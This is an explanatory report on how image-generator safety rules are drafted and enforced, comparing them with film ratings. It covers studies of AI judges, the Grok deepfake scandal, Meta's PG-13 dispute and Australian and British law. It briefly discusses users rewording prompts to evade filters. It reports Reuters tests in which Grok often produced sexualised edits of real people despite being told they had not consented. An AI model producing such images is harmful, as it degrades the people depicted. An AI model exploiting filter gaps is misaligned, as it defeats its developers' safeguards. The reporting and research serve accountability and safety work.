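The Board also found problems with the wording and placement of Meta's rule, which prohibited "derogatory sexualized photoshop" and appeared in its policy on bullying and harassment. The Board recommended replacing "derogatory" with "non-consensual" and "photoshop" with a broader term for manipulated media. It also wanted Meta to move the rule to its policy on sexual exploitation, where users would be more likely to look for it. "Non-consensual" describes the actual harm, but a reviewer can't tell from a picture whether the person consented. The Board therefore suggested treating AI generation as a sign that the person hadn't.

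In June 2025 the Board considered a manipulated video in which the Brazilian footballer Ronaldo Nazário appeared to promote an online game, and ruled that Meta should have removed it as a scam. Meta allowed only specialist teams to enforce part of the relevant rule. The Board wanted ordinary reviewers to have specific indicators to look for. Replacing "strong violence" with a list of visible features applies much the same remedy to violence.

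An appeals body like this can review only a tiny share of a large platform's decisions. It is useful to people drafting rules mainly because it publishes its reasoning, which OpenAI's users don't get when ChatGPT refuses a request. Unlike the British appeals committee, the Board also hears from people who think a decision was too lenient.

### Whether to publish detailed rules

Companies often withhold the details of their safety rules because people could use those details to evade the checks. Withholding them is easier to justify for image generators than for film boards, because some users try hundreds of reworded prompts to find one that gets past the checks.

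OpenAI has argued for openness about its general rules, saying in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it wanted AI that people can "access, understand, and help shape". Joanne Jang, who led its work on model behaviour, wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that the company was moving from blanket refusals to a more precise approach aimed at real-world harm. She also thought that AI lab employees shouldn't be "the arbiters" of what people may create, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT*. That is hard to reconcile with leaving "certain contexts" undefined, since employees then decide what the phrase means and users can't see what they decided.

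The case for secrecy is strongest for how a filter works. If users know that a prompt check blocks "blood" but not "red syrup", they can ask for syrup. Knowing that the company forbids close-ups of open wounds helps them much less, because they still need to get a close-up past the image check. In OpenAI's April test, the image check caught 129 of the 156 forbidden images that the prompt check had missed, or 83%. Determined users might get past the image check more often than OpenAI's test prompts did, but they can also learn much about an unpublished rule by trial and error.

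Film studios often edit their work to meet published criteria, for instance by removing blood to get a PG-13 rating. If a user of an image generator moves the camera back until a soldier's wound is barely visible, the picture complies with the company's published rule and the company has no reason to object. If it does object, the rule probably left something out, as critics of bloodless gunfights say about the American film criteria. Keeping the rule secret would make the omission harder for outsiders to notice.

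Publishing examples carries somewhat more risk. A large collection of pictures just inside the limit could help someone design prompts that land just outside it, and developers need to hold some images back for testing anyway. But describing a few dozen cases, and naming the feature that decided each one, would give users most of the benefit. For particularly dangerous material, such as instructions for making a weapon, even a precise description of what is missing could be harmful. Ordinary gore and adult nudity don't have that problem, so developers have little reason to keep those limits vague.

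## Experiments with AI judges that apply written image rules

A precise limit only helps if whoever applies it can tell which side a picture falls on. Researchers can test this with AI judges. They change the wording of a rule, or how they present it to the judge, and measure how the answers change. Some have also given judges earlier decisions to follow, much as boards use precedent.

### Turning a rule about fatal injuries into a checklist

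In *MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling* (2025), Wang, Hu and colleagues, mostly from Meta and Rutgers University, tested a method called CLUE. They wanted a judge that could apply new rules without training on human-labelled images. They used 14 rules, nine about nudity and sexual content and five about injury and death.

CLUE starts by having a language model score each rule for objectivity from 1 to 10. The model rewrites any rule that scores below 9 until it reaches 9. Seven of the 14 rules needed rewriting. Rewriting raised one rule's score from 7 to 9. The original prohibited showing people or animals with bloody injuries that "appear shocking and seem likely to cause their imminent death", and the new version covers injuries that "indicate imminent death based on the severity of the injury".

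The rewrite removed "shocking", which depends on the viewer. But the judge still has to predict whether someone will die, which even a doctor might struggle to do from a picture, so a 9 seems too high. The scores also vary a little even when a rule's wording stays the same. A rule against showing people in a shower or bath got a 10 in the original list and a 9 in the revised one.

A language model then splits the rule into preconditions, and an image breaks the rule only if it meets all of them:

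- A person or an animal is visible.
- The body has visible, bloody injuries.
- The injuries seem likely to cause imminent death.

A small, fast model first compares each image with every rule and drops the clearly irrelevant ones. In testing, this removed about two-thirds of the rules while keeping 96.6% of those that the images broke. The judge then takes the remaining rules one at a time and answers yes or no to each precondition.

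CLUE asks the judge the same question with and without the picture and compares the probabilities of "yes", because the likelier answer can be wrong. InternVL2-76B, the largest judge in the test, gave "yes" a probability below 50% for many pictures that did show fatal injuries. CLUE treats the precondition as met if adding the picture greatly raises the probability of "yes", and as unmet if adding it clearly lowers that probability. Background details can also mislead a judge, so CLUE can remove the main figure from the picture and ask again. Blood on the ground led one model to report wrongly that an animal's throat was slit. If the answer is still uncertain, the judge reasons through the question in writing.

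Under this rule, a picture of the First World War soldier whose leg is gone below the knee clearly shows a person with a bloody injury, but he may live because a medic is tying a tourniquet. The rule could therefore allow a close-up of an open stump and block a less gory picture of a dying man. If the drafter was worried about gore, a more objective way of predicting death wouldn't fix this problem.

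### How much each step helped

Wang and colleagues generated about 700 images that broke a rule and 700 that they called borderline but safe. These are the results for InternVL2-76B:

| What the judge was asked | Accuracy | Violations caught |
|---|---|---|
| **Whether the image contains anything unsuitable for public viewing** | 71.8% | 62.6% |
| **Whether it breaks any of the 14 rules, answering directly** | 85.5% | 79.7% |
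| **Whether it breaks any of the 14 rules, reasoning first** | 82.2% | 75.3% |
| **CLUE's questions** | 94.8% | 95.9% |

The researchers tested CLUE with parts removed. With a smaller InternVL2 model, the full method was 87.4% accurate. Accuracy fell to 82.7% without the preconditions, and to 66.6% without the correction for the judge's bias towards certain answers. Drafters can split a rule into preconditions themselves, but the correction, which affected accuracy more, requires access to the model's probabilities.

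CLUE scored 96.3% on the rule about fatal injuries, while the simple question about public viewing scored 100%. The prompts for the supposedly borderline pictures described a man with a scraped knee, a soldier in a dusty uniform after a fall and a patient with a bandaged arm. CLUE had no advantage because none of the prompts described a terrible wound that someone might survive, so the judge never had to decide whether an injury was fatal.

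CLUE helped much more with rules that an ordinary viewer wouldn't guess. It scored 97% on a rule against kissing with teeth exposed and 99% on a rule against two people touching on a bed, while the simple question scored 49% on both. A written rule apparently makes the most difference when it differs from what the model would classify as unsuitable without it.

CLUE is also slow, averaging 102 seconds per image with the largest model on four high-end processors. That rules it out for checking every picture from a popular generator, but Wang and colleagues suggest using it to label training images for a faster judge.

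Newer models still have trouble applying a whole list of rules at once. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) reports that judges' answers about a full ruleset can contradict their answers about its individual rules. Some models spent so long on one rule that they never reached the others, while Gemma-4-31B usually examined only the rules that seemed most likely to apply. Summaries of their reasoning suggest that GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 also skipped rules. Requiring a separate answer for each rule before the overall verdict didn't reliably fix the problem. Asking about one rule per query, as CLUE does, avoids the problem, though every extra check can add wrongful refusals.

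### The cost of a 90-degree rule

Wang and colleagues published a before-and-after test for only one of the seven rewritten rules. Under the original rule, which scored 6 for objectivity, people in swimwear or underwear shouldn't have their legs spread "in a suggestive way". The revised rule replaces that phrase with "an angle exceeding 90 degrees", and accuracy rose from 74% to 98%.

This gain is too large to be chance, but the revised wording may not explain all of it. Each version of the rule seems to have had its own 100 test images, so the second set may have been easier. The safe images for the revised rule came from prompts describing, for example, a person standing casually in swim trunks or one sitting cross-legged on a blanket. A judge could classify these correctly without being able to tell 85 degrees from 95.

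The revised rule is easy to check, but nobody is worried about the angle itself. The rule would block a synchronised swimmer, and a gymnast if a leotard counts as swimwear, but allow an obviously sexualised pose at 80 degrees. Blocking the swimmer would count as a success in the 98% figure because her picture does break the rule.

Whether the precise rule is worth having depends on how closely it matches the harm. If the angle correctly predicts whether a picture is sexualised for 80% of pictures, a judge that follows the rule 98% of the time will be right about sexualisation for between 78% and 82% of them. That is better than the 74% for the vague rule, even if "suggestive" captures the harm perfectly. But if the angle is right for only 70% of pictures, the judge will be right for at most 72%, and the vague rule is better. A developer can estimate how often the angle is right by asking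 people who haven't seen the rule to label pictures as sexualised or not.

The other rewritten rules have the same weakness. The rule about two people touching on a bed, for example, would block a picture of a mother lying beside her newborn baby. Drafters can keep the precise wording and add exceptions for sport or family life, but then the judge has to work out how the exceptions and the main rule fit together.

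### Exceptions and missing context

In *RuleSafe-VL*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI judges handle rules with exceptions. They divided the published policies of platforms such as Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok into 93 small rules, then recorded 92 relations between them. For example, an exception for raising awareness can override a ban on depicting sexual violence. One rule can also change another's threshold or determine whether the other applies.

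The researchers then assembled 2,166 pictures with accompanying text, covering nudity, dangerous behaviour and injury. They tested ten models, four of which appear below with two trained human experts. The first three columns of scores are on a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms:

| Judge | Which rules apply | How rules interact | Whether there is enough evidence to decide | Cases decided correctly in every context |
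|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.4** | 56.8 | 55.5 | 51.7 | 30.0% |
| **Gemini 3.1** | 68.8 | 64.8 | 38.6 | 28.5% |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 69.3 | 63.4 | 58.6 | 34.7% |
| **Qwen3-VL-8B** | 63.0 | 37.1 | 59.2 | 35.4% |
| **Human experts** | 91.2 | 86.7 | 88.9 | 84.2% |

For the last column, the picture and text stayed fixed while the context changed. The audience was either general or made up of children, and the purpose was medical, educational, public safety or unstated. One wrong answer failed the whole case. The experts still passed 84% of cases, while no model passed much more than a third. A developer who allows open wounds in a first-aid manual but not in a children's story can't assume that the judge will get both right. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, which may do better.

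Judges also had trouble identifying cases with too little information to decide. When Lu and colleagues gave them the list of small rules and relations along with the policy, scores rose by at most 5.5 points, and GPT-5.4's fell by about four points. Prompting them to reason step by step didn't help consistently either.

The researchers suspect that the strongest models force a decision when they should wait for more information. This probably explains only part of the problem, because GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 also did badly on cases where the text and the picture were each enough to decide. Whatever the cause, rule writers can make the task easier by stating a default, such as "if the request gives no purpose, apply no exception".

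LLaVAGuard-7B, a model trained specifically for image safety, had the best score for recognising prohibited content (83.7) but scored only 4.7 on understanding how rules interact. It seems to have learned what harmful pictures look like, but not how the rules in a policy work together.

### The same picture under different policies

An AI judge may recognise harmful content but ignore the policy it was given. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by showing judges 265 images, each under seven or eight sets of rules on average. Nearly every image was allowed under some sets and blocked under others. For example, a policy for medical education might permit nudity that a family policy would block.

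The researchers produced the correct answers much as a rating questionnaire does. Three models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it showed a real weapon or a medical setting, and fixed rules turned the majority answers into a decision. The models agreed on 97.5% of the facts, but high agreement was easier to reach because they answered about 53 questions per image and the answer to most was presumably "no". Anyone who disputes a label can trace it to a particular fact or rule.

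| Judge | Correct decisions | Correct under both an allowing and a blocking policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 57.3% | 18.8% |
| **GPT-5.4** | 67.8% | 45.5% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 74.2% | 50.6% |
| **PolicyShiftGuard-7B** | 78.1% | 72.1% |
| **People** | 89.0% | Not reported |

Guessing would get about 50% of decisions right. A judge that ignored the policy and always gave the same answer for an image would score zero in the last column, so Claude Sonnet 4.6's 18.8% suggests that it often kept the same answer when the policy changed.

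The researchers' own model, PolicyShiftGuard-7B, is much smaller than competing commercial models. They trained it on pairs in which one policy allows an image and another blocks it. When they removed the part of the training that compares the two, the model's combined score for missed cases and false alarms fell from 76.9 to 59.2. Drafters of written guidance could likewise give examples in pairs that differ by one fact or one rule.

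In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) used an image editor to make safe versions of 62 unsafe pictures. They changed only the unsafe part of each scene, for instance by turning a weapon into a camera. People then labelled every original and edited picture under five policies. The most permissive policy allowed every picture, while the strictest could prohibit a couple's embrace.

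A model trained only on the most permissive policy labeled everything safe and scored zero under the other four. This was almost inevitable because "safe" was the right answer to every training example. More informatively, training on the strictest policy raised the model's score under that policy from 70 to 84 but lowered its score under the most permissive one from 47 to 41. Training a judge on one version of a safety specification may therefore make it worse at applying the next.

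Adding a new category seems easier than reversing an old decision. In *SAFEVISION*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) gave their model definitions of eight categories that it hadn't learned in training, including alcohol, gambling and cults, with four written examples. The larger version of SafeVision did about as well as general-purpose models such as GPT-4o, and much better than two other specialised safety models. But a model can recognise many of the new categories, such as guns and fire, by sight, and none required it to allow something it had learned to block.

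Xu and colleagues also varied the examples and found that detailed explanations helped the larger model more than category names alone. Its accuracy rose as they added examples, peaked at four and then fell, perhaps because it relied on the examples and gave too little weight to the definition. The smaller model tended to use its old categories however they presented the new ones. Developers should therefore test each judge to find the best number of examples.

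SafeVision's policies also changed during training. When the model misclassified an image that the policy didn't cover, GPT-4o revised the policy. Boards learn from hard cases in a similar way. A developer who lets a model revise its policy should have people approve each revision, because otherwise the model may decide what the company prohibits.

### Earlier decisions beside the rules or instead of them

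*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) tested whether past decisions could replace written guidelines. For each new case, software found the 15 most similar past cases. A person or a language model marked which were true precedents, and those precedents determined the outcome. The cases were comments that moderators of three Reddit communities had kept or removed, and social media posts that two groups of people had rated for toxicity.

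In four of the five groups, people and language models made more accurate decisions with precedents than with guidelines, by 16 to 23 percentage points for people and 21 to 33 for language models. The exception was AmItheAsshole, a forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. Chen and Zhang suggest that its moderators tolerate so much ambiguity that precedents add little.

Precedents generally helped only when they were binding. People who saw the same earlier cases but could decide as they liked did no better than people using guidelines, except on AmItheAsshole. So adding a few examples to a rule may achieve little unless the judge has to say which ones apply and follow them.

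However, "accurate" here meant matching the group's earlier decisions, which gives precedents a built-in advantage over written guidelines. If moderators routinely ignored one of their own rules, a judge could learn this from the precedents but not from the guidelines. A judge that follows precedents also repeats the mistakes in them. For example, one trained to follow the BBFC's R18 decisions from late 1998 would have kept passing videos that the board's own guidelines excluded.

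Chen and Zhang used only text, but *Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions* (2025) extends the idea to images. The system builds a database of precedents, partly by having a model criticise and revise its own predictions, and retrieves the most relevant ones for each new case. This is meant to help when policies change and labelled images are scarce. It may still fail on new or abstract cases if the model can't connect the objects in a picture with the relevant kind of harm.

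More recent models don't all use precedents in the same way. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) tested seven models on requests that they had to approve or deny under written rules. Four followed the recorded decisions in very similar cases. One of the four, DeepSeek, did so even when told not to rely on those decisions. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol showed no such tendency. Following precedent is useful if the recorded decisions are right, but it can also spread one wrong label to every similar case.

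When shown past cases without the decisions, all six Claude and GPT models approved fewer requests after seeing cases that deserved approval than after seeing cases that deserved denial. The models may have judged each new request by contrast with those cases. If the same happens with pictures, a library of mild examples would make a judge stricter and a library of gory ones would make it more lenient, which is probably the opposite of what the drafter intended. A developer can check for this by running the same images with and without the examples.

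A good test would also separate the effect of the precedents from the effect of the rules. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) describes a way to do this for text. It compares judges given only written rules with judges also given the five most similar precedents, and separately measures what rule descriptions add to precedents. In one version, arbitrary codes replace the policy names. If a judge does equally well with the codes, it is probably matching precedents rather than relying on what the names mean.

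### Using disagreement to find unclear wording

Developers can find some faults in a rule before anyone labels an image. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested five OpenAI models on text scenarios that forced them to choose between values. In the scenarios where models disagreed most, all five broke OpenAI's specification 5 to 13 times as often as in the others. In some of these scenarios, following one principle meant breaking another.

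Three leading models then judged whether the responses complied with the specification. They agreed only moderately because they interpreted its wording differently. In other cases, very different responses all passed, which suggests the specification was too loose to distinguish a good answer from a mediocre one. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that this imprecision gives substantial discretion to the people and algorithms that rank a model's answers during training.

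The same method should work for image rules. A developer could give a draft rule and 200 pictures to three different judges, then read their explanations wherever they disagree. If one judge treats a bruise as an "injury" and another doesn't, the developer knows to define "injury". But people also disagree about generated images because their values differ, and rewording the rule won't settle those disagreements.

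Agreement between AI judges doesn't necessarily show that they are applying the written rules. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compared recent models on posts that moderators had acted on and found that the models' decisions were highly consistent. Yet in one comparison, neither model cited 36.7% of the policy's rules. The sample may have contained no posts that broke those rules, or the models may have been relying on a general sense of what is harmful. A drafter could check which explanation is right by writing a test case for each uncited rule.

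The models' remaining differences followed a pattern. Gemini 3.5 labelled some posts "porn" that Gemma 4 had labelled "sexual", and labelled others "rude" that Gemma 4 had labelled as intolerance or a threat. Switching models could therefore cause abrupt ratings drift.

### Which pictures get into the tests

Researchers often remove ambiguous cases, which are the ones a rule drafter would most like to see. Lu and colleagues dropped cases that were still ambiguous after expert review. *SafeGRPO* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to score pictures and instructions for safety from 0 to 10, then discarded items scoring between 3 and 7. This makes sense for training, since doubtful labels may teach a model to judge wrongly, but the BBFC does the opposite in its public consultations. A judge that scores 95% on the remaining cases could do far worse on the pictures that users and developers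 argue about.

Labels can be a problem even for clear pictures. In the CLUE experiment, the researchers used the same rules to write the prompts, label the images and instruct the judge. The judge would probably have scored very well even if those rules had banned something harmless, such as pictures of people in red hats, so a high score doesn't show that the rules prevent harm.

A judge can also learn patterns specific to one dataset. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026) trained judges on UnsafeBench, a collection of images labelled safe or unsafe. Training on these labels raised one model's score from 73 to 90, but the researchers thought this was partly because it had memorised patterns shared by the training and test images. A similar judge trained on several tasks at once scored 89 on UnsafeBench but only 49 at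 comparing two images for safety, where the untrained model scored 73. A judge that had learned through trial and error to reason before answering scored 85 on UnsafeBench and 82 on the comparison, so it seems to have learned something more general.

Song and colleagues computed their labels from recorded facts, but when people audited a sample, about 5% of the labels failed. A judge that agreed with every label would probably be repeating some of these errors.

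## Companies and laws that apply film classifications to generated images

A developer can avoid writing its own limits by borrowing a familiar film rating. Elon Musk's company xAI did this with the American R rating, and Meta did something similar with PG-13. Australia's Parliament wrote film classifications into its internet law, and a review for the British government recommended holding pornography websites to the standards for pornography on disc. But film ratings exist to guide viewers, and some of the worst harm from generated images falls on the people they depict.

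### Grok and the R rating

Grok Imagine, the image and video generator in xAI's chatbot Grok, has a "Spicy" mode for sexual material. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reports a January 2026 post in which Musk said that, with adult settings on, Grok would allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", much as R-rated films do. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) reproduces most of the post, dated 14 January. In it, Musk excluded real people, called R-rated films on Apple TV "the de facto standard in America" and said the limit would vary in other regions according to their laws.

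On 12 March, Musk made a much broader statement: "If it's allowed in an R-rated movie, it's allowed in Grok Imagine." The entertainment site Netflix Junkie quotes it in *Elon Musk’s Grok Is at Par With ‘R-Rated’ Movie Standards*.

The January version is usable because a checker can see whether an image shows upper-body nudity, and the rule doesn't allow such images of real people or children. There is also a reasonable case for what it allows. No real person is exposed if the person pictured is imaginary, adults can already see such nudity in mainstream films, and the comparison to films tells users roughly what to expect.

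The March version has none of those limits and covers violence, drugs and sex as well as nudity. It's much harder to apply, because American raters judge whole films, not individual shots. Taken literally, the rule allows any shot that has ever appeared in an R-rated film. The most extreme shot raters ever accepted, perhaps because it lasted two seconds in a serious drama, would then set the limit for every picture, and users could ask for that shot without the rest of the film.

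An AI judge would also have trouble finding out what an R rating allows. The raters of *Bound* reportedly accepted a bare breast but rejected the implied movement of a hand, a distinction that would be hard to guess from the published criteria. The raters' ballots are confidential, so xAI can't learn from their reasons. Children under 17 can also see an R-rated film with a parent or guardian, so the rating doesn't mean that a film is only for adults.

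### The pictures of real people

In December 2025 X let its users use Grok to edit photographs that other people had posted. Users began asking for pictures of real women in bikinis or sexual poses, and Grok posted the results publicly.

Three estimates of the scale are all very large but differ widely. The New York Times (2026) counted 4.4 million images in nine days and estimated conservatively that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a statistical model and put the share at 65%, or about three million, counting men and children too. A third analysis put it at 85%, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Mayor and City Council of Baltimore v. X Corp* (2026), the city's lawsuit against X and xAI. The three covered different people and periods, and researchers can also define "sexualised" narrowly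 or broadly.

The Center also estimated that 23,000 of the images appeared to depict children. Silverman (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* that the Center extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 images out of about 4.6 million. The sample would have included about 100 such images, so sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. That range doesn't account for mistakes in judging who looked like a child.

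The scandal began before Musk announced the R-rated rule, so the rule didn't cause it. Both companies also had written rules that should have prevented much of the abuse. According to Baltimore's complaint, xAI banned the sexualisation of children and "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner". X banned intimate pictures produced or shared without the subject's consent. Grok's images broke these rules on a huge scale, so xAI's failure to enforce them was at least as serious as any fault in the wording.

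The wording of xAI's rule on likenesses did have a gap, though. A picture of a woman in a bikini isn't normally pornographic, so a checker could decide that the rule didn't cover it. Such a picture is also very mild by film standards. An adult in swimwear can appear in a PG film, and American raters don't require a PG-13 for nudity unless it is more than brief. An R-rated limit would therefore allow many of the pictures that caused the outcry.

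### What Reuters found after the new curbs

On the same day as Musk's post about nudity, X said it had stopped the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people into "revealing clothing such as bikinis", even for paying subscribers, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). X said it would block users from generating such pictures only in places where they were illegal. xAI was to do the same in the Grok app, but Siddiqui and colleagues found that Americans could still make them there. The same request could therefore get different answers depending on the user's location and version of Grok.

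Nine journalists then tested Grok for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). They submitted fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another, and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. They told Grok that the people in the pictures hadn't consented. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, which carries the Reuters story, gives the results:

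| Dates in January 2026 | Requests | Sexualised images produced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **14–16** | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| **27–28** | 43 | 29 | 67% |

The fall from 82% to 67% could be due to chance because there were so few requests. In 31 of the first 45 cases, the reporters had also told Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. In 17, they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused all of the same or nearly identical requests.

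The reporters chose the requests, so the percentages don't show how often Grok complied with ordinary users. But the decision was unusually easy, because the requests said that the person in the photograph had not agreed to the edit, which a checker normally has to guess. Grok often complied anyway.

The reporters didn't ask for full nudity or explicit sex, and Grok produced neither. So all 74 pictures were probably mild enough for an R-rated film, and a perfect AI judge applying Musk's March rule would have allowed them.

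Grok also rarely gave a reason when it failed to produce the requested picture. Of the 24 failures, only seven came with a message calling the request inappropriate. In other cases it gave no response, showed a generic error or produced a picture of somebody else. Outsiders can't tell which of these were safety decisions.

### Adding consent to the rule

Film boards can concentrate on viewers because the people on screen are normally actors who agreed to appear. An R-rated film may include a humiliating scene, but the actor read the script and the audience knows it's a performance. When a stranger edits someone's photograph, that person hasn't agreed to it, and the picture has no story around it to show that it's invented.

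Riana Pfefferkorn pointed out in PBS's *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images* that people may be shown in images without using the service, since others can post pictures of them or their children. Age checks and adult settings don't help them, because both control only who makes or sees the picture.

A safety specification therefore needs a separate rule about consent, which can give a different answer from the severity rule:

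| Request | If the limit is an R-rated film | If editing real people needs consent |
|---|---|---|
| **An invented adult, topless** | Allow | Rule doesn't apply |
| **A gory wound on an invented soldier** | Probably allow | Rule doesn't apply |
| **A colleague's photograph, edited into swimwear without permission** | Allow | Refuse |
| **The user's own photograph, edited into swimwear** | Allow | Allow, if the service can confirm who it is |

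A checker can't see consent in a picture, so the drafter has to base the rule on something else. One possible rule is "Do not edit a photograph of a real person to remove clothing or add a sexual pose, unless the service has confirmed that person's consent." The checker can compare the uploaded photograph with the result, and it doesn't have to guess if it treats everyone in an uploaded photograph as real and not consenting. This would wrongly refuse some people who want to see themselves in a new swimsuit, which seems a minor drawback. Requests that name a real person without uploading a photograph would need a separate check.

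In January 2026 the attorneys general of 35 American states and territories, including the District of Columbia, asked xAI for a different control that would let every X user decide whether Grok could edit their content, according to the D.C. Attorney General's office in *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*. This would work well for people who post photographs of themselves, but when someone else posts the picture, the choice belongs to the poster and not the person in it.

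Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI and X, on 23 November 2026. Both states allege that the companies misled consumers about Grok's safeguards, and Oregon also argues that offering the tool without adequate safeguards was unlawful in itself. Virginia says its investigators got inconsistent results from Grok. The courts haven't ruled on either case.

SpaceX replied that people had deliberately evaded its safeguards and that it had tightened them promptly. According to Silverman, the company said its classifiers screen every prompt and check every output. Its protections are meant to refuse "explicit images of minors or real people". But if both checks look only for explicit images, both will pass a degrading picture of a real person in swimwear, because no rule covers it. X's January curb on revealing clothing closes part of that gap, but as worded, it covers edits by the Grok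 account on X, not everything Grok can generate.

Months later, WIRED found that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. By then, xAI warned users in its terms that Grok might produce "sexual situations", but still banned using it for abuse. Neither the warning nor the general ban specifies which images a checker should refuse.

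### Meta's dispute over PG-13

On 14 October 2025, Meta announced that the PG-13 film rating would guide what Instagram showed teenagers by default. It also applied the idea to teenagers' conversations with its AI systems. In *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, Mosseri and Wang (2025) set a goal that its AIs shouldn't give teenagers "age-inappropriate" answers, meaning ones that wouldn't fit in "an age-appropriate movie".

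That goal has the same fault as the Dallas film ordinance, because it uses "age-appropriate" to explain "age-inappropriate". A checker could apply the goal only by knowing what the film raters would accept, and those raters were not involved in the system.

The Motion Picture Association objected the same day and sent a cease-and-desist letter two weeks later. It called Meta's claims "false and highly misleading" (Ortutay, 2025, *Meta hit with cease-and-desist letter over use of ‘PG-13 ratings’*). The Association's raters are parents who watch entire films, whereas Meta seemed to rely heavily on automated tools. The Association argued that Meta's restrictions "literally cannot be 'guided by'" PG-13 without following the same process. It also worried that parents let down by Instagram would lose faith in film ratings.

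Meta replied that it wanted to explain its policies in terms parents already knew. It said it had never meant to suggest that the Association was a partner or had rated anything on Instagram.

In December Meta changed the wording to "inspired by movie ratings for ages 13+". Meta and the Motion Picture Association announced a settlement on 31 March 2026, described in the Association's *Meta Agrees to MPA’s Limits on “PG-13” References for Instagram Teen Accounts* (2026). Meta agreed to mention PG-13 much less and to add a disclaimer that its moderation systems "are not the same as a movie ratings board". But Meta said it wasn't changing the teen settings themselves, so the settlement affected only how the company described its filter.

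The Association publishes its criteria, and Netflix rates its own catalogue under the standards of two foreign boards, so the Association goes too far in saying that nobody can follow its criteria without its raters. But those boards check some of Netflix's decisions. Meta had no similar check when it referred to PG-13, so parents had no way to test that claim about the results.

American film ratings are an especially poor choice for a company to borrow without the raters who apply them, because the written limits on violence are so vague. The company would also have to choose which decade's PG-13 films to use as examples, since the violence allowed at that rating has changed over time.

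Meta could make its claim testable by showing parents of teenagers a sample of allowed and blocked pictures, asking whether each would belong in a PG-13 film, and publishing how often their answers matched its system's decisions. The Association would probably still object to the use of its trademark, but parents would learn more from the rate of agreement than from the disclaimer.

Meta's rules for AI characters show another limit of the comparison. Teenagers could use only characters focused on subjects such as education, sport and hobbies, "not romance". A PG-13 film can include a romance because the teenager only watches it, whereas a teenager talking to an AI character takes part. In January 2026 Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to all AI characters while it built a new version. The general assistant remained available.

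### Australia's online classes

Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 uses film classification to define the material that internet services must act on. Class 1 is material that the Classification Board has refused to classify, or would be likely to refuse. Class 2 is material that has an X 18+ or R 18+ rating, or would be likely to get one. The class of anything that isn't a film, publication or game depends on how the Board would classify it if it were a film.

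This lets the law cover a picture that somebody has just generated and that no board will ever see. It also means that an image generator's developer has to predict what the Board would decide, for instance whether the picture is likely to offend a reasonable adult. The courts have deliberately left that value judgment to the Board.

Classifications are hardest to predict at the line between class 1 and class 2, where two Review Board panels split over X Corp's videos. The audit of Netflix's tool doesn't help here, because the tool hadn't refused anything.

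The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, has made the task somewhat easier with industry standards that took effect in December 2024. One covers generative AI services with a high risk of producing such material, and platforms that distribute AI models. It divides the most serious part of class 1 into named kinds, such as child sexual exploitation material, pro-terror material, and extreme crime and violence. A developer can write a more specific check for each of these than for "whatever the Board would refuse".

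Further industry codes cover material that is legal for adults but unsuitable for children, including pornography and high-impact violence. The last of these took effect in March 2026. The codes require age checks for AI chatbots that can produce such material, so whether a picture falls in class 2 matters even when it is legal.

Because Australia's Online Safety Act borrows definitions from film classification, ministers who revise the film guidelines may move the line between class 1 and class 2 online material without amending the Act. A developer who writes "would be R 18+ in Australia" into a specification should therefore record which version of the guidelines applies and retest borderline images after every revision. Delia Rickard's independent review of the Act, which the government released in 2025, recommended defining online material without relying on film classification.

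Australia's Act uses film classes for material that may harm viewers, but it already has a different test for images that harm their subjects. A separate part covers people who share an intimate image, including an altered one, without the consent of the person in it. Under that part, the regulator doesn't have to ask how the Classification Board would rate the image.

### Offline pornography standards in Britain

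British law has long been stricter about pornography on disc than online. The BBFC rates explicit videos R18, and cuts or refuses those that break the law or its own rules. For example, it doesn't allow sex with a "real or apparent lack of consent". The Online Safety Act, as passed in 2023, had no equivalent for websites. It required them to check viewers' ages and act on illegal content, but a legal video that the BBFC would reject could stay online.

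Gabrielle Bertin, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, recommended in a February 2025 review for the government that the law prohibit online whatever it prohibits offline. She also proposed independent checks of websites' content, which the BBFC could carry out. Later that year the BBFC reported that most adults in its own survey supported the principle of having the same standards online and offline. The government started with a narrower plan to outlaw pornography that shows strangulation.

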